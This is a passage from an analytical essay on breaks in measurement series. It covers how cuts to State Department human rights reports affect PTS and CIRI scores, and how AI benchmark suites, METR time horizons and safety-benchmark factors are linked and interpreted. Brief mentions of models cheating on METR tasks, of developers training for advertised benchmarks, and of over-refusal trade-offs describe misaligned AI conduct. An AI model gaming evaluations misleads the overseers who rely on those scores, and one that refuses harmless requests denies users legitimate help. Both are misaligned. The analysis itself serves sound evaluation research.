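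Elliott Abrams, who ran the department's human rights bureau in the early 1980s, takes a position between the two in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*. He doesn't object to shorter reports and calls the new ones "generally honest", because the summaries for friendly governments such as Saudi Arabia and Egypt still list torture and arbitrary arrest. But he calls the report on El Salvador, another ally, a whitewash.

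### What the indices use

Most of the deleted material doesn't affect the Political Terror Scale (PTS), because Haschke's codebook excludes censorship, trial procedures and legal restrictions on civil society. Opinio Juris' *The Trump Administration's Subversion of the State Department's Human Rights Reporting* (2025) criticizes the department for ignoring Hungary's attacks on democratic institutions, the media and LGBTQ+ people, but PTS coders wouldn't have counted most of that. For the same reason, harsher passages about free speech in Brazil and the United Kingdom shouldn't worsen those countries' scores.

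The department has dropped the section "Denial of Fair Public Trial", which contained the passage on political prisoners in the 2023 report on El Salvador. The PTS and CIRI both count political imprisonment, so this deletion matters more than the heading suggests. Losing the section on prison conditions matters less, since the PTS generally excludes hunger and overcrowding unless officials impose them deliberately. However, the PTS does count beatings by guards, which reports sometimes describe in that section.

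The reports on El Salvador show what happened to the text that coders do use. The table compares the State Department's *2023 Country Report on Human Rights Practices* with the State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*:

| | Report on 2023 | Report on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Credible reports of unlawful killings, disappearances and torture | No credible reports of significant abuses |
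| Killings | Two human rights groups counted 79 and 71 deaths of detainees, of which they considered 33 and 13 violent or possibly violent | "Several reports" of unlawful killings; a minister's count of 115 deaths in prison since March 2022 |
| Disappearances | 1,376 cases of families without confirmation of what had happened to a detained relative | Reports of enforced disappearances; eight complaints to the ombudsperson |
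| Torture | Interviews with more than 100 released detainees, many describing systemic abuse; five complaints to the ombudsperson about police | Ten complaints to the ombudsperson about police |
| Political prisoners | Named cases | No section |

Torture complaints about police rose from five to ten, while the summary changed from listing credible reports of torture to listing no significant abuses. The department also removed human rights groups' figures on killings, disappearances and torture. Nearly all the remaining figures on these subjects come from Salvadoran authorities, who have an obvious reason to play down abuse.

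A careful Political Terror Scale (PTS) coder shouldn't give El Salvador the best score just because of the summary. Under the codebook, coders must use the evidence in the report, and "several reports" of killings is still evidence. But the report now lacks most of the details that would justify words such as "widespread", and coders must choose the milder score when in doubt. Someone who codes only the summary, or trains a computer program on it, would get a much larger false improvement.

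The new layout also creates a problem for automated coding. Killings, disappearances and torture used to appear together in the first section. In the new report on El Salvador, they are in three separate sections, "Life", "Liberty" and "Security of the Person". A program that reads only the first section would now miss disappearances and torture.

### How the scores changed

The Political Terror Scale (PTS) team scored all 198 State Department reports on 2024 and added the scores to the existing series. The post announcing the scores has no warning about the cuts to the reports, and the codebook, updated in September 2025, has no special rule for the shortened reports. This is consistent with the team's position that it scores reports and not countries, but users have to discover the break in the series themselves.

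The averages hardly changed. They can be calculated from the new release and Political Terror Scale's *2024 PTS Release* (2024), which covers 2023 (higher is worse):

| Source of the reports | Reports on 2023 | Average score | Reports on 2024 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 194 | 2.40 | 198 | 2.36 |
| Amnesty International | 154 | 2.67 | 153 | 2.65 |
| Human Rights Watch | 105 | 3.15 | 104 | 3.16 |

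The State Department average fell by 0.04, equivalent to about eight countries each improving by one level while the rest stayed the same. This drop may overstate the effect of the cuts, because the two averages cover different sets of places. If the four additional reports all scored 1, they alone would have lowered the average to 2.37.

This is weak evidence for Richards's view that coders respond to particular words and not to the length of a report. If length itself mattered much, removing two-thirds of the text should have made the scores noticeably milder. The evidence is weak because much of the deleted text was on subjects that PTS coders ignore. It also does little to test Fariss's theory, in which monitors become stricter partly by looking harder for abuse, because the editors cut the text after embassy staff had already looked for it.

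A stable average can also hide large errors for a few countries. If El Salvador alone improved by a full level, the world average would fall by only 0.005. A better test would compare changes in State Department and Amnesty scores for the countries that critics say the department favoured. If only the State Department scores improved, softer text would be the likely reason.

CIRIGHTS is more vulnerable to the cuts than the PTS because it also scores rights whose sections have disappeared, such as fair trials and free elections. Its coders would have to treat a missing section as missing data. CIRI's best score for torture covers both "not practiced" and "unreported", and applying that rule to a deleted section would give the country a perfect score. Cingranelli, who works on CIRIGHTS, has described the department's reporting as consistent up to the most recent edition, which suggests that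 he regards the new one as a break.

### What the changing-standard model would do

The latent scores from Fariss and colleagues end in 2019, so the cuts haven't affected them. Anyone who extends them to 2024 will have to deal with two kinds of change at once. The Center for Gender and Refugee Studies' *State Department Sabotages Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* (2025) says that the administration heavily edited all the reports and gave some countries a "special" review.

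The model can correct for a cut that makes every country look better by the same amount, because its thresholds for State Department items can move in 2024 and the event records keep the cut from shifting the world average. But it has only one set of thresholds per item per year, so it can't make a separate correction for El Salvador.

Suppose that nobody's conduct changes. The cuts make all 198 countries look 0.5 units better, and softer wording makes 20 of them look better by one more unit. The average country then looks about 0.6 units better. If the model had only the State Department item to judge individual countries by, it would treat the 0.6 as a more lenient standard and the rest as a change in conduct:

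| | Looks better by | Model attributes to a lenient standard | False change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 countries with softer wording | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 better |
| 178 other countries | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 worse |

The world average is correct, but the model wrongly shows improvement in 20 countries and a slight decline in all the others. In practice the errors would be smaller at first, because Amnesty and Human Rights Watch scores would pull the estimates back and the model assumes that conduct changes slowly. If the softer wording continued for several years, more of it would show up as improvement. The model estimates all years together, so some of the false improvement could spread back to years before 2024.

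The United Kingdom was on the memo's list of 20 countries, but the report on it criticizes restrictions on speech at length, so being on the list didn't guarantee softer treatment. Global News found that the reports still criticized widespread abuses in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, although Human Rights Watch objected that the report on Russia didn't acknowledge how widely the authorities imprison people for political reasons.

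The same instruction can affect countries differently. If police torture two people in one country and 500 in another, the one-incident rule leaves each report with a single example. Words such as "systematic" may still distinguish the two, but the scores will probably separate bad governments from very bad ones less sharply, which in the model is a drop in the item's discrimination. The model can absorb part of this drop by moving the item's thresholds apart, but it holds discrimination constant across years.

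Political imprisonment would need special care because Fariss now uses it as an anchor. If a researcher added scores based on reports that no longer have a section on political prisoners, the model would treat the missing information as evidence of fewer prisoners worldwide. In this case, even a cut that affected every country equally would produce a false improvement. Researchers should therefore not anchor the trend on political imprisonment after 2023.

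### Possible remedies

Researchers could drop the State Department scores from 2024 onwards, but they would lose many countries, because Amnesty and Human Rights Watch cover fewer. The missing countries tend to have fewer abuses, so switching from State Department to Amnesty scores would raise the 2024 average from 2.36 to 2.65. That would look like a serious deterioration, though it comes only from changing the source.

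Another option is to treat the new reports as a separate series with its own thresholds and discrimination. This would account for the loss of sharpness and warn users not to read the two periods as one continuous trend. It wouldn't correct the favourable treatment of particular countries, because the same thresholds and discrimination would still apply to every country in the new series.

Country-specific thresholds address that problem but bring back the identification problem. If El Salvador's threshold can move freely in 2024, any score is compatible with any level of conduct, so its State Department report adds no information to the model. Freeing the thresholds for every country is much like dropping the source. A more useful version would free them only for countries under special review and estimate the shifts from other sources. Researchers should choose those countries before looking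 at the scores, or they could explain away any result they disliked.

Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch are the obvious alternatives, but neither can fully replace the State Department's reports. Amnesty's *The State of the World's Human Rights* (2026) warns that a country's absence doesn't mean it had no violations, and that the length of entries shouldn't be used to compare countries. Human Rights Watch's latest world report covers just over 100 countries, according to its *US* (2026). The Human Rights Measurement Initiative instead surveys human rights researchers and lawyers, as it explains in Columbia Gorge News, but its civil and political rights data cover only 62 countries.

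These sources may be getting weaker at the same time. Freedom House notes that many organizations cited in the 2024 reports have sharply reduced their work after disruptions to their US funding. If local groups document fewer abuses, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch may hear about fewer of them too. Agreement between the remaining sources would then be weaker evidence that they are accurate.

The best evidence would come from the drafts that staff had largely finished before January 2025. If the department or Congress released them, coders could score the draft and published version of each report without knowing which was which. Because both versions describe the same country in the same year, a consistent difference in scores would come from the editing. Researchers could then estimate the correction for each country instead of assuming it. Until then, it is probably best to keep the State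 Department scores for 2024 but mark them as a break in the series, and to rely on other sources for countries where the wording changed most.

The next edition may add another break. It was legally due on 25 February 2026, but there is no sign of its release. Early that month, The Standard's *Human Rights Watch warns US heading to 'authoritarianism'* (2026) still referred to the edition covering 2024 as the latest. A spokeswoman had said the next one would have a "much more distinctive and clear framework", according to The Spokesman-Review. The Congressional Research Service describes reported November 2025 instructions for embassies to cover diversity policies, gender-transition surgery among children and the prevalence of abortion. Most of that would fall outside the PTS. If no edition appears, the codebook's rule is to record the State Department score as missing, which would at least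 make the gap visible.

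## Linking one test suite to the next

School testing agencies can't reuse an exam that students have already seen, so they write a new one, which breaks the series, and then link its scores to those of the old one. AI researchers have the same problem when a benchmark becomes too easy for models and someone replaces it with a harder one. Most of their methods for linking scores come from school testing.

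### How school tests do it

Besides repeating old questions or having the same students sit both exams, an agency can split one group at random and give each half a different exam. It can also pool the answers from all years and fit a single item response model, in which every question has one difficulty and every student one ability. Pooling saves a step, but it still needs overlap, because nothing in the pooled data connects two exams that have no questions or students in common.

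An agency that analyses each exam separately ends up with two scales. Each analysis sets its own zero and its own unit, usually by giving the average student a 0 and making the standard deviation 1. A straight line converts one scale to the other:

θ* = Aθ + B

Here θ is a student's ability on the new exam's scale and θ* is the same ability on the old exam's scale. A corrects for the different units and B for the different zeros. The difficulty of a repeated question converts in the same way. The agency can therefore estimate A and B by comparing each repeated question's difficulty in the new analysis (b) with its difficulty in the old one (b*):

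A = SD(b*) / SD(b)

B = mean(b*) − A × mean(b)

Here is an invented example with three repeated questions:

| Question | Difficulty on the new scale (b) | Difficulty on the old scale (b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The old difficulties are 1.2 times as spread out as the new ones, so A = 1.2. The old difficulties average 1 and the new ones average 0, so B = 1. This year's average student, at 0 on the new scale, is therefore at 1 on the old scale. Last year's average student was at 0 on the old scale, so students have improved by one unit.

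Suppose the answer to question 2 leaked, so this year's students find it easier and its difficulty is −0.6 instead of 0. The same formulas then give A = 1.13 and B = 1.23, and these values overstate the improvement by almost a quarter. Agencies reduce this risk by repeating many questions and dropping any whose difficulty changes very differently from the rest.

### The reading scores of 1986

Dropping odd questions doesn't help if something affects all the repeated questions at once. This happened in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students. Its 1986 results showed reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds falling so steeply in just two years that the analysts didn't believe the drop and held the results back.

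Many of the 1986 reading questions were the same as in 1984, but they now shared booklets with subjects such as maths and science, and their order and time limits had changed. In 1988 the analysts gave the 1984 and 1986 versions to randomly chosen groups of students and found that the changes in booklets and procedures explained much of the fall in scores.

Albert Beaton, who investigated the fall with Rebecca Zwick, concluded that anyone who wants to measure change shouldn't change the measure. NAEP has since run a long-term trend test that keeps the old procedures, separate from a main test that its designers can modernize. When the designers updated the trend test in 2004, they again gave the old and new versions to random groups.

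AI researchers can't follow Beaton's advice for long, because most tests become too easy for models within a few years. But they can copy the 1988 experiment, and more easily, because they can run the same saved model on both versions without the first run affecting the second.

### The error of a trend

Even a careful link is uncertain, because repeated questions never all shift by exactly the same amount. The OECD, which tests 15-year-olds around the world in its PISA study, includes this uncertainty when it calculates the error of a trend:

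error of the trend = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages, and these errors come mostly from testing only a sample of students. In maths, the United States averaged 478 in 2018 (standard error 3.2) and 465 in 2022 (standard error 4.0). The OECD put the link error between those rounds at 2.24 points. The standard error of the trend is therefore √(3.2² + 4.0² + 2.24²) ≈ 5.6, and the 95% interval for the 13-point fall is about 2 to 24 points.

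The link error makes little difference for a single country, where the standard error of the trend would be 5.1 without it. It matters much more for the OECD average, which fell by about 15 points. That average has a standard error of only about 0.4 in each assessment, so the standard error of the trend would be 0.6 without the link error and is 2.3 with it.

Testing more students wouldn't reduce the link error, because every student's score is converted using the same link. Similarly, a developer who tests a hundred more models on a new AI suite learns more about that suite but nothing about how it compares with the old one, unless some of those models have also been tested on the old one.

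### Why a headline score can stay at 73%

Suppose a developer replaces its safety suite with a harder one, and tests only one model, Y, on both:

| Model | Score on the old suite | Score on the new suite |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | – |
| Y | 73% | 50% |
| Z | – | 73% |

The best model scored 73% on the old suite last year, and the best model this year scored 73% on the new suite, so the top score hasn't changed. On a logistic curve with a discrimination of 1, a score of 73% puts a model one unit above the suite's threshold. The new suite's threshold is one unit higher than the old suite's, so this year's best model is two units above the old threshold and would score 88% on the old suite.

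This assumes that both suites measure the same trait (which is far from obvious for safety) and that they measure it equally sharply. Y's two scores can't confirm the second assumption, because one shared model isn't enough to estimate both A and B. If the developer also runs X on the new suite, its score would settle the matter:

| Discrimination of the new suite | X on the new suite | Z on the old suite |
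|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 95% |
| 1 | 27% | 88% |
| 2 | 12% | 82% |

A developer should rerun at least two old models on a new suite, and preferably more. The models should be well apart in ability, since two models with nearly the same score give little information about how the new suite's unit compares with the old one's.

### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the pooling approach to AI capabilities. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores a full table would contain. Pooling still works because each model has scores on at least four benchmarks, which is enough to link old benchmarks to new ones through shared models.

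They assume that model m scores on benchmark b according to

score(m, b) = σ(α(b)(C(m) − D(b)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the formula for a single test item, with a whole benchmark in place of the item and its average score in place of a pass or fail. A computer program then searches for the values of C, D and α that make the formula's predictions closest to the actual scores.

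Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit of the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Choosing a different benchmark changed the estimates very little.

The model also assumes that D stays fixed over time, and this assumption matters more for trends. In the terms of the human rights debate, this is a constant-standard model, and every benchmark in it is an anchor. If scores on an old benchmark rise because its questions have leaked or because testers have found better prompts, the rise will appear in the model as a gain in capability.

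On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, leaving out random sets of benchmarks, the median estimate was 0.54. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one or two odd benchmarks, although this check wouldn't detect a flaw that most benchmarks share.

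They also looked for one such flaw, that developers may train their models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. They split benchmarks from 2024 onwards into those that leading developers had reported and those that none had. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only about ten benchmarks in each group, the test could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

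### Where the method is weakest

The biggest simplification is using a single number to describe everything a model can do. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tend to do better than predicted on GeoBench. If new benchmarks involve more coding than old ones, models that are good at coding will appear to improve faster, partly because of the change in what researchers test.

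Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions, but it took many other scores from outside sources that used different prompts and tools. Such differences can affect scores even when the questions stay the same, as NAEP's 1986 results show.

Ho and colleagues think that their statistical model overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. If every model scores about 2% on a new benchmark, a slope of 1 puts its difficulty 3.9 units above the models' capability, while a slope of 2 puts it only 1.9 units above. We can't tell from the scores which slope is right until some models start to do well. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are therefore provisional, and forecasts of when models will master them are even more so.

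The results also depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes it count twice, even though the questions and answers are the same. For example, if one benchmark implies a capability of 2.0 for some AI model and another implies 2.6, weighting them equally gives 2.3. Splitting the second benchmark in two raises the result to 2.4. Fitting the statistical model to individual questions would avoid this, but many developers publish only averages.

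### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as results come in. Epoch AI reports that the index drew on 41 benchmarks by June 2026. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Based on Ho and colleagues' capability estimates for these two models, 0.55 units correspond to roughly 13 to 16 points on the index.

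In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These overall scores don't show how the models differ by subject. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

In October 2026, however, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The difference could come from new test results for Fable 5.1 or for other models. Epoch AI warns that because it fits all scores together, a model's score can shift slightly even if its own results haven't changed. Two points are only about two months of progress, but they are also the whole gap that Lee reports between the top two models. Anyone tracking the index should therefore download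 the full series again after each update, because adding the latest score to an old copy would mix two scales.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a given job. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index. Epoch AI tried them and four other models on real tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

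### How METR's old estimates changed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. It gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The formula resembles the earlier ones:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

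Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task and h is the model's time horizon. METR can measure a task's difficulty by timing people on it, without relying on the models' own scores. This should make it easier to replace tasks, since the time a person needs for a task doesn't depend on which suite it is in.

In practice the choice of tasks still matters. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of its suite with 228 tasks instead of 170. It had added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. It also moved to different software for running the tests. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. These seven appear in its comparison with both an old and a new estimate:

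| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models are the same in both columns, so the differences between the columns must come from the tasks, the software or chance. To check the software, METR ran three models on the new tasks with both systems and found only minor differences, so the tasks and chance are the main remaining explanations.

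Because these models were tested on both suites, their results can also be used to estimate A and B. If θ is the natural logarithm of the horizon, converting from the old suite to the new one gives A ≈ 1.27 and B ≈ −1.1. A model with a horizon of about an hour has roughly the same horizon on both suites, while weaker models have shorter horizons on the new suite and stronger models have longer ones.

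Stretching the scale by a factor of 1.27 should shorten the doubling time by the same factor, from 165 days to 130. METR's new estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days. This raises estimated growth from about 4.6 times a year to 6.9 times a year, though the models are largely the same. METR considers the new suite better, and because faulty tasks were removed, the old suite may well have made progress look too slow. But someone who compared the two doubling times without knowing that the suite had changed would probably conclude that progress had sped up.

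The link is much less reliable for a single model than for the trend. It would convert Opus 4.5's old horizon of 289 minutes into about 446, but METR measured 320 when it reran the model. Rerunning is better where possible. METR couldn't rerun some old models because they were no longer available, and it still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Its doubling time for the whole period since 2019 therefore mixes results from the two suites. That doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the long-run trend is robust, since the earliest points didn't change.

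Human time is a less reliable anchor for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Results for long tasks also depend more on how the data are analysed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

By then the best models were solving most of the tasks in the suite. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR added a warning to its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

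In November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks are welcome, but they make linking harder. If models are weaker at judgment than at coding, a suite with more judgment tasks will give them shorter horizons, and A and B can't correct for a change in what the suite measures.

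METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had never precisely defined the range of tasks from which it draws its suite, and that different reasonable extensions of the suite could therefore produce quite different trends. A clear definition would help more than a better formula, because researchers could at least use it to decide which tasks belong in the next suite.

### Does the scale have a natural unit?

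Even a perfect link only puts models on the same scale. To say that progress is speeding up, you also need to know that a unit at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a unit at the bottom. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no current measure of AI capability has this property.

Temperature scales have equal intervals, because going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better than one who scores 4, but it would make little sense to call them 50% better at maths. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models, so the dispute is about the distances between them.

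Ho and colleagues get those distances from the logistic curve, which makes the step from 50% to 73% equal to the step from 73% to 88%. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. In the example of models X, Y and Z, the straight line would put Z at 96% on the old suite instead of 88%. The two fits are too close to tell from the scores alone which distance is right.

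If each benchmark can have its own curve, the problem gets worse. You can then relabel the capability scale in any way that keeps the models in order, and bend the curves so that every predicted score stays the same. Here are three versions of the same history:

| Year | Capability C | Relabelled as e^C | Relabelled as √C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
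| Progress appears to be | steady | speeding up | slowing down |

This resembles the identification problem in human rights scores, but here the uncertainty is about the spacing of the scale rather than its level in each year. Assuming that all benchmarks share one curve removes the ambiguity, but the spacing then depends on that assumption.

The relabelling also explains why two popular charts of AI progress look different. The Epoch index has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. According to Epoch AI, when the index started, a 5-point increase corresponded to about a doubling of the horizon. The charts therefore mostly show the same progress on different scales.

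Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the rise from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Few people would accept this, but that doesn't mean the index is right. Epoch AI calls its scale linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but impressiveness is hard to check.

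School testing agencies face the same difficulty when they try to put children of different ages on one scale. Lewis notes that some methods make children's scores seem to spread out with age, while others make them seem to bunch together, and there is little evidence for which is right.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' rate of improvement rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 in April 2024. They are cautious about their detection method because it found an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none. But METR's horizons also seemed to grow faster from around 2024, which seems to strengthen the evidence for an acceleration.

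Lewis thinks Epoch AI's and METR's results may agree because they share a flaw. In 2024, developers started to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At about the same time, researchers began to publish many new benchmarks for maths, coding and reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. METR's suite likewise combines very short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. In both cases, scores would have started to rise faster when models reached the newer or longer tests, even if the models were improving steadily.

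Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The fitting procedure is supposed to correct for steeper benchmarks so that they don't create a false acceleration. The correction could fail if the newer benchmarks also measure a somewhat different ability that reasoning models happen to be good at.

Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that tests models without outside tools. This fits Lewis's explanation, because WeirdML is a single test whose scale doesn't depend on joining old benchmarks to new ones. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation, which is that developers hadn't focused their training on that kind of test and that there was only about a year of earlier data from which to detect a change. The three measures that showed an acceleration mostly cover maths and programming, where developers can check answers automatically,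 so the acceleration could be real but limited to such work.

A better scale doesn't always make progress look steadier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rises steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

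According to Timothy B. Lee, the best models' time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, and reached 12 hours only 14 months later. The models therefore progressed more slowly through mostly easy tasks than through the harder ones that followed. The acceleration would probably look larger on Fithian's scale, which is evidence against it being only an artefact of METR's scale.

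The choice of unit also affects a more recent claim. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio calculated from a benchmark index was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a point near the top of that index represented a quarter less progress than a point lower down, the ratio would fall to about 1.4. The interval doesn't include this kind of error, but METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for its overall conclusion. It also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

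Some comparisons avoid the problem by measuring the gap between models in time. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored about the same on cybersecurity in October 2026 as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Stretching the scale would not change this result, because it depends only on which models have equal scores and when they came out. The comparison still requires both groups to have taken comparable tests.

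## What AI safety benchmarks have in common

Linking two test suites only makes sense if both measure the same trait. Safety may not be a single trait, because it includes refusing dangerous requests, answering harmless ones, telling the truth and avoiding prejudice, and a model can get better at one of these while getting worse at another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common traits in eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items, which they ran on up to 192 models.

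### From eight benchmarks to three factors

They fitted a separate item response model to each benchmark, which gave each AI model eight ability estimates. They then correlated each pair of abilities across the 134 AI models with a valid score on every item, and used factor analysis to find a smaller number of traits, called factors, that could produce those correlations.

If a single factor lay behind all the benchmarks, the correlation between benchmarks i and j would be

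r(i,j) = λ(i)λ(j)

Here λ is a benchmark's loading, or how strongly its scores follow the factor. In an invented example, two refusal tests with loadings of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81, and a test of whether models answer harmless requests, with a loading of −0.8, would have a correlation of −0.72 with each of them. If the example also included two truthfulness tests that had a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the refusal tests, they would need loadings of about 0.7 to match their correlation with each other, but zero to match their lack of correlation with the refusal tests. No single factor can do both, so the analyst adds another.

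In the real data, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly. Its error on a standard index (RMSEA) was 0.32, where researchers usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. These are the three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were judged |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
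| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity program; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

SORRY-Bench tests much the same thing as HarmBench, and abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, the harder part of Cui and colleagues' over-refusal test, where a model does well by answering. Cui and colleagues had already found the same trade-off. Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but fairly closely related to contextual harm (0.65).

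Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two factors" as the solid conclusion, and three is less certain. The RMSEA did not meet the usual standard with any number of factors, and one of the criteria for choosing the number supported two. When they fitted factor models directly to the individual items, adding a third factor improved predictions for unseen models by less than half as much as adding the second had, and a fourth helped much less.

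### Is it the trait or the judge?

The last column of the table suggests that the factors may partly reflect differences in how answers are judged, not only differences between traits. All four benchmarks in the first group use language models as judges, and both in the last group search answers for set phrases. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so you would expect it to group with HarmBench, but it grouped with a set of health questions. Do-Not-Answer, also a refusal test, grouped with TruthfulQA.

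A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), gives some support for this. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Two tests that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order. Capability tests with the same stated aim generally did, but safety tests with the same stated aim often agreed only weakly. The average correlation between tests with the same aim was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability.

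Desai and colleagues then checked what made two benchmarks' rankings similar. Whether both benchmarks used an AI judge predicted similarity better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. A quirk of one judge can't fully explain this, because replacing the default judge on four benchmarks changed the results very little. But the benchmarks that use AI judges are mostly about refusing requests, so it's hard to separate the effect of the judging method from the effect of the subject.

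Having a language model judge the saved AdvBench answers would help test what the contextual-harm factor reflects. If AdvBench then moved into the same group as HarmBench, the factor would mostly reflect the phrase search.

### Other limits of the factor analysis

The 192 models aren't independent of one another, and 36 of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many entries on a capability leaderboard are variants of a few base models, which makes results look more precise than they are and pulls the factors towards the largest families. The same could happen here, and a behaviour that Qwen models share could be mistaken for a trait of models in general.

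AI safety benchmarks also have far more items than models to test, whereas a school exam usually has more students than questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few models or their abilities aren't normally distributed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran into a similar problem. When they split the set of models in half, the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Priors that discouraged extreme values raised this to 76%, which still leaves a good deal of noise in individual items.

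Each model answered each item only once. For a typical model that was run again, the score changed on about a quarter of TruthfulQA items, though much of this noise averages out over 817 items. The 1,024-token limit could also lower or raise the scores of models that reason at length before answering, depending on how the judge treats an unfinished answer.

For anyone tracking a trend, the most important limit is the one that came up with mass killing and torture: a pattern across models at one time needn't match how they change over time. Here is an invented example:

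| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer, 2024 | 95% | 60% |
| Permissive developer, 2024 | 75% | 90% |
| Cautious developer, 2026 | 98% | 80% |
| Permissive developer, 2026 | 85% | 95% |

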